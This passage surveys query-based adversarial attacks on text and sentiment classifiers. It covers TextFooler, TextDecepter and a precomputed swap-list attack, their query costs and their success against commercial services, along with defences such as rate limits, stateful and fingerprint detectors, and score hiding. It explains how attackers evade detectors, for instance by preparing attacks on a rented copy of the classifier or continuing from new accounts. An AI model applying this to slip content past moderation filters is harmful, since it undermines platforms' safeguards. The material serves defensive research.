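Researchers could make much of this available by publishing a log for each attacked text, with every query, the reply and the number of words changed. Guo and colleagues provide some of this information by plotting, for the smallest budget, how many of their altered texts stay below each level of change. With a full log, a reader could apply the 10% limit to LeapAttack's 93.57% result and see how much of the conflict with *PivotAttack* remains.

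## The cost of queries: money, rate limits and detection

For an attack on a single text, queries cost very little money. Li and Yang based their estimate of $0.50 to $1 per attack on 1,000 queries of 500 characters each, at Google's prices. In units of 1,000 characters, the attack uses

1,000 × 500 ÷ 1,000 = 500 units,

which at $1 to $2 per 1,000 units comes to $0.50 to $1. This adds up the characters of all the queries before dividing. If a service charges at least one unit per query, the same attack uses 1,000 units and costs $1 to $2, and a shorter text saves nothing.

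Language model providers usually charge by the token, which is about four characters of English. A 500-character text with brief instructions comes to about 200 tokens. Suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Then 1,000 queries cost $0.40 for input and about $0.02 for one-word answers. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the output costs another $5.

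At a flat price of $1 per 1,000 queries, some familiar attacks would cost:

| Attack | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, the twenty-word review | 61 | $0.06 |
| TextFooler, short film review | 166 | $0.17 |
| TextFooler, long film review | 1,134 | $1.13 |
| Particle swarm, Yelp review | 62,346 | $62 |
| Preparing a table of swaps with PWWS | 3.85 million | $3,850 |
| Rewriting a claim with GPT-4o | Up to 10 | $0.01, plus $0.30 to $0.50 for GPT-4o |

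An attack that uses few queries can still be expensive, since the GPT-4o fees alone would cover several hundred queries. Failed attempts also raise the average cost of each successful attack.

Someone who wants to get one fraudulent message past a filter will hardly notice a cost of 17 cents, but a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message can't afford it. Researchers also face large bills because they attack many texts. Running TextFooler on 1,000 long film reviews would cost $1,134 for a single victim model. Researchers who run the victim model themselves use computing time instead, and Belde and colleagues cite the burden on those with few GPUs as a reason to develop attacks that need less computation.

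### Attacks on commercial services

*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) attacked Google's sentiment service using only its labels, although the service also returned scores. The attack uses the fact that a word swap may flip the label of part of a review even when it doesn't flip the whole. It first queries each sentence separately. It then groups the sentences whose label is the opposite of the review's and adds others until the group gets the review's label. The group is probably close to the point where the label changes, so a single swap is more likely to flip it. The attack ranks synonyms that flip the whole review first, then those that flip their own sentence, then those that flip a group.

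On short film reviews, the attack reduced the service's accuracy from 76.4% to 16.7%. It used about 110 queries per review, which cost 11 cents at the price above, and changed 10.2% of the words. For example, replacing "beautiful" with "resplendent" in "strange and beautiful film" changed the service's label to negative. TextBugger, which uses scores, had fooled the same service on 86.9% of reviews while changing only 3.8% of the words, compared with a success rate of 78.1% for TextDecepter. Working without scores therefore meant changing more words and succeeding somewhat less often, although TextBugger can also misspell words.

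Later attacks on commercial services, such as Yu and colleagues' attack on Amazon's and *SEP-Attack* on Google's, were prepared mostly on other models.

### Rate limits and blocked accounts

A rate limit that protects a provider's servers from overload does little against text attacks. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's image service then allowed each user 1,800 queries per minute. At that rate, TextFooler's 1,134 queries for a long film review would take 38 seconds.

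Limits on finished products can be much stricter. If a website accepts one comment per minute from each account, 61 queries take an hour and 1,134 take 19 hours. If it accepts five per day, 61 queries take 12 days and 1,134 take 227 days.

Failed attempts may matter more than the waiting time. Of TextFooler's 61 queries about the review, 60 return the original label. If the classifier were a filter for toxic comments, it would block 60 of the attacker's comments before one got through. A site could close each account after three blocked comments, without checking whether the comments resemble each other. The attacker would then need about 20 accounts, and each might require a new phone number.

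These limits protect a product only if the attacker has to experiment on the product itself. If the website uses a classifier that anyone can rent, the attacker can run the attack directly on that classifier for a few cents, see its scores, and submit only the finished comment to the website.

### Remembering past queries

A provider can notice an attack in its records because the attack consists of many near-copies of one text. Each of TextFooler's 61 queries keeps at least 17 of the review's 20 words. Researchers call a detector stateful if it stores past queries and looks for such copies.

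Chen and colleagues built an early detector of this kind for images. A neural network converts each image into 256 numbers, with similar numbers for images that look alike. The detector keeps these numbers for each user's recent queries. When a new query arrives, it finds the 50 most similar ones in that user's history and raises an alarm if their average distance from the new query is below a threshold. The provider then closes the account and clears its history.

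*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the neural network with fingerprints made of hashes, which are short codes that change completely if their input changes. The detector rounds an image's pixel values, hashes every run of neighbouring values (usually 20 or 50 values long), and stores 50 of the hashes. It adds a secret value before hashing so that outsiders can't predict which hashes it will keep. It raises an alarm when more than 25 of a query's hashes match those of a single earlier query from any user.

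| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for each query | 256 numbers | 50 hashes |
| Compared with | The same user's queries | All users' queries |
| False alarms | 0.1% of training images, by design | Below 0.1% of test images |
| Typical first alarm | After about 51 queries | After 2 to 6 queries |
| Response | Close the account | Reject the query |

Li and colleagues reject suspicious queries instead of closing accounts, because closing an account is a harsh penalty for a false alarm and a determined attacker can open another. Rejection works only if the detector catches nearly all of an attack's queries. In their tests on small images, the detector of Chen and colleagues flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries because it cleared its history after each alarm. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time. The fingerprint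 detector flagged 69% to nearly 100% of attack queries, and no attack succeeded against it within 100,000 queries.

Fifty hashes per query take the provider at most 1,600 bytes to store, so a million queries need less than 2 GB. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the provider remembered each user's last 10,000 queries, the cost of producing one altered image undetected would rise from about $20 to about $1,500. Storing that history would cost the provider less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

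### From images to text

Image attacks often need thousands of queries, while many text attacks need only a few dozen. A detector that looks for 50 similar queries would raise about three alarms during TextFooler's 166 queries for a short film review, but none during a label-only attack with a budget of 50.

Fingerprints look more promising, and programs used them to find plagiarism and spam before Li and colleagues applied them to images. Suppose a detector hashes every run of five consecutive words. The twenty-word review contains 16 of these runs. Replacing "warm", "honest" and "carry" changes six of them and leaves ten intact, so a detector that links texts when more than half of their hashes match would link the altered review to the original.

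It could also catch a label-only attack that begins with a heavily altered text, because the attacker's later queries are near-copies of earlier ones. The version with six replacements shares only one run with the original review, but when the attacker restores one word, the new text shares at least 11 runs with the previous query.

Direct evidence for text is limited. Li and colleagues left text to future work in 2020, but the published version (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how the method extends to text classification. *Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* (2022) describes a stateful detector for text and reports a detection rate of over 99.9% against several attacks. A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every query would reach 100%.

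Even a small false-alarm rate can be a problem. Suppose a service receives a million legitimate queries and 1,000 attack queries a day. A detector that catches every attack query and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 2,000 alarms a day, half of them false.

The rate may also be higher in real use than in tests. The detectors above were set up or tested on mostly unrelated images, but *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that honest queries can be very similar. A surveillance camera, for example, sends many nearly identical frames. With text, a company might check a 20-word message template many times, changing only the customer's name. If the name is in the middle of the message, two versions share 11 of their 16 runs of five words. Two queries in an attack might share the same number.

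Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to separate the two cases by also looking at scores. An attacker chooses new queries based on earlier results, so the scores in an attack should be related over time, while the scores for successive camera frames should not depend on each other in this way. Their image detector had a false-alarm rate of at most 0.06, compared with 0.42 for earlier detectors, and still caught the attacks. The method may work less well for text, because some text attackers choose many queries in advance. For example, TextFooler's first 21 queries are the same whatever the model returns.

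If an attacker uses a language model to rewrite whole sentences, fewer words match between queries. A detector could compare meanings instead, but it might flag honest users of a fact-checking service, since many of them may ask about the same claim in different words. If the attacker prepares the text on another model and submits it once, the detector has no earlier queries to compare it with.

*Mind the Gap* notes that attackers have repeatedly adapted to published defences and broken them, so detection rates for known attacks are probably too optimistic.

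### One list of swaps for attack and defence

Sending fewer queries makes an attack harder to notice. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) presents an attack on sentiment classifiers designed with this aim, and a defence based on the same data. The attack uses a list of word swaps prepared in advance, like the guided attack of Yu and colleagues.

To build the list, they took the 200 most frequent words in a collection of film reviews, leaving out stop words and names, and attacked reviews containing them with a modified TextFooler. The score of a swap is

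C + L + F − S ± ε.

C is the fall in the model's confidence, and L is the swap's influence in a simple model fitted to the classifier's answers. F is the number of times the swap flipped a label, divided by the number of times the attack replaced that word. S is the change in similarity to the original text, and ε is a reward or penalty based on past attacks. The printed sign of S seems wrong. A swap that distorts the meaning makes S negative, so subtracting S raises the score, but Enhos and colleagues intend such a swap to lower it.

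The attack uses separate lists for positive and negative texts. It queries the original to choose a list, then makes swaps from that list, highest-scoring first, until the label flips or it has tried 30. It then undoes any unnecessary swaps. If the list put "cordial", "frank" and "bear" first, attacking the twenty-word review would take seven queries: one for the original, three for the swaps and three to test whether each swap is necessary. These steps need only labels, although preparation needs scores.

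Enhos and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 texts, using a BERT classifier trained on 1,000 film reviews:

| Attack | Success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.0% | 106.7 | 14.1% |
| Explain2Attack | 99.4% | 39.3 | 4.1% |
| List from the victim model | 98.5% | 29.1 | 5.4% |
| Same list, after 2,000 more attacks | 99.7% | 27.5 | 5.4% |
| List from a similar model | 97.7% | 31.2 | 5.0% |

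Five English teachers gave 100 altered texts their original label 95.6% of the time, but often found the wording clumsy or unnatural.

The best version used 30% fewer queries than Explain2Attack, its closest rival, but this advantage is uncertain because the rivals' query counts seem too low. Explain2Attack needed 22 times as many queries as in this test when Hossam and colleagues ran it on long film reviews with BERT. TextFooler's 106.7 queries are also too few to rank the words of an average 215-word review by deletion. The test may have used shorter texts, or the count may leave out some queries.

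The average query counts exclude preparation. The paper gives conflicting figures for the number of attacks used in preparation, but the lowest is 100,000, which would take at least 100,000 queries. The best version uses 11.8 fewer queries per text than Explain2Attack, so it would have to attack about 8,500 texts to save that many queries. Preparing the list on another model avoids the preparation queries and works almost as well.

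The defence treats every incoming text as if someone had attacked it. It corrects the spelling and reverses swaps that appear on the list. For example, it might change "brainy" back to "brilliant", since replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" tends to make positive reviews look negative. It then takes a majority vote over the labels of the original and restored versions. If the vote is tied, it chooses the opposite of the original label.

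With the defence, the classifier had an accuracy of 91.9% on unaltered texts. On texts altered by TextFooler, the defence had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.4, compared with 93.5 for the best rival defence. On texts altered by PWWS, its score was 88.4, slightly below the best rival's 88.8. The defence did well against TextFooler partly because the list came from a version of the same attack.

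Enhos and colleagues also emphasise how accurately the defence recovers the original words. When it reversed a swap, it restored the exact word 78.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for a rival defence, FGWS. But it reversed only 22.1% of all swaps, while FGWS reversed 68.9%. Multiplying these rates gives the share of all changed words restored exactly, which is 17% for the defence and 29% for FGWS.

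The list must come from the model it protects. When Enhos and colleagues protected a convolutional network with BERT's list, its accuracy on unaltered texts was 62.3%, compared with 90.5% with its own list. A provider can meet this requirement because it can query its own model as often as it likes. But an attacker can prepare a list on a different model, and the provider's list may not include the attacker's swaps.

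### Hiding or blurring scores

A provider can also make replies less informative by withholding scores, rounding them or altering them slightly, but each of these makes the service less useful to honest users. For example, a moderation team might automatically remove comments with a toxicity score above 0.95 and send those between 0.5 and 0.95 to a person. If the provider returned only labels, the team couldn't tell the two groups apart.

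Rounding preserves more of the scores' usefulness but gives weaker protection. Suppose the service cuts off every score after the first decimal. When the attacker ranks the review's words by deletion, "warm" still stands out because deleting it lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8. "Honest", "performances" and "carry" now look the same as the words that have no effect. The attacker might have to test synonyms for all 20 words instead of four, which takes up to 200 queries instead of 40. But the attacker can still identify the useful synonyms. "Cordial" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, and adding "frank" lowers it to 0.5.

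Other defences change the scores to mislead the attacker while leaving almost all labels the same. With *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen et al., 2022), an image classifier kept 80.59% accuracy under a score-based attack with 2,500 queries, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defence. The method also made the scores match the model's actual accuracy more closely, so honest users might benefit. However, Fu, Luo and Guo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, found that attackers who adapt to the defence can get around even the best earlier method of this type. Their own method was more robust in tests on images.

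Truncating scores or adding noise to them leaves the label available, and label-only attacks can fool BERT on most short film reviews with few queries. Lee and colleagues are therefore too optimistic about text models when they write that a provider can easily defend against score-based attacks with these measures. The texts that label-only attacks produce are often clumsy, and TextDecepter, one such attack, changed more words than TextBugger did, so hiding scores may reduce the quality of altered texts more than their number.

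Withholding scores may still be useful alongside a stateful detector. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that attacks are harder to detect when the model returns scores. A detector like Lee and colleagues' would work even if users saw only labels, because the provider can still use the scores internally.
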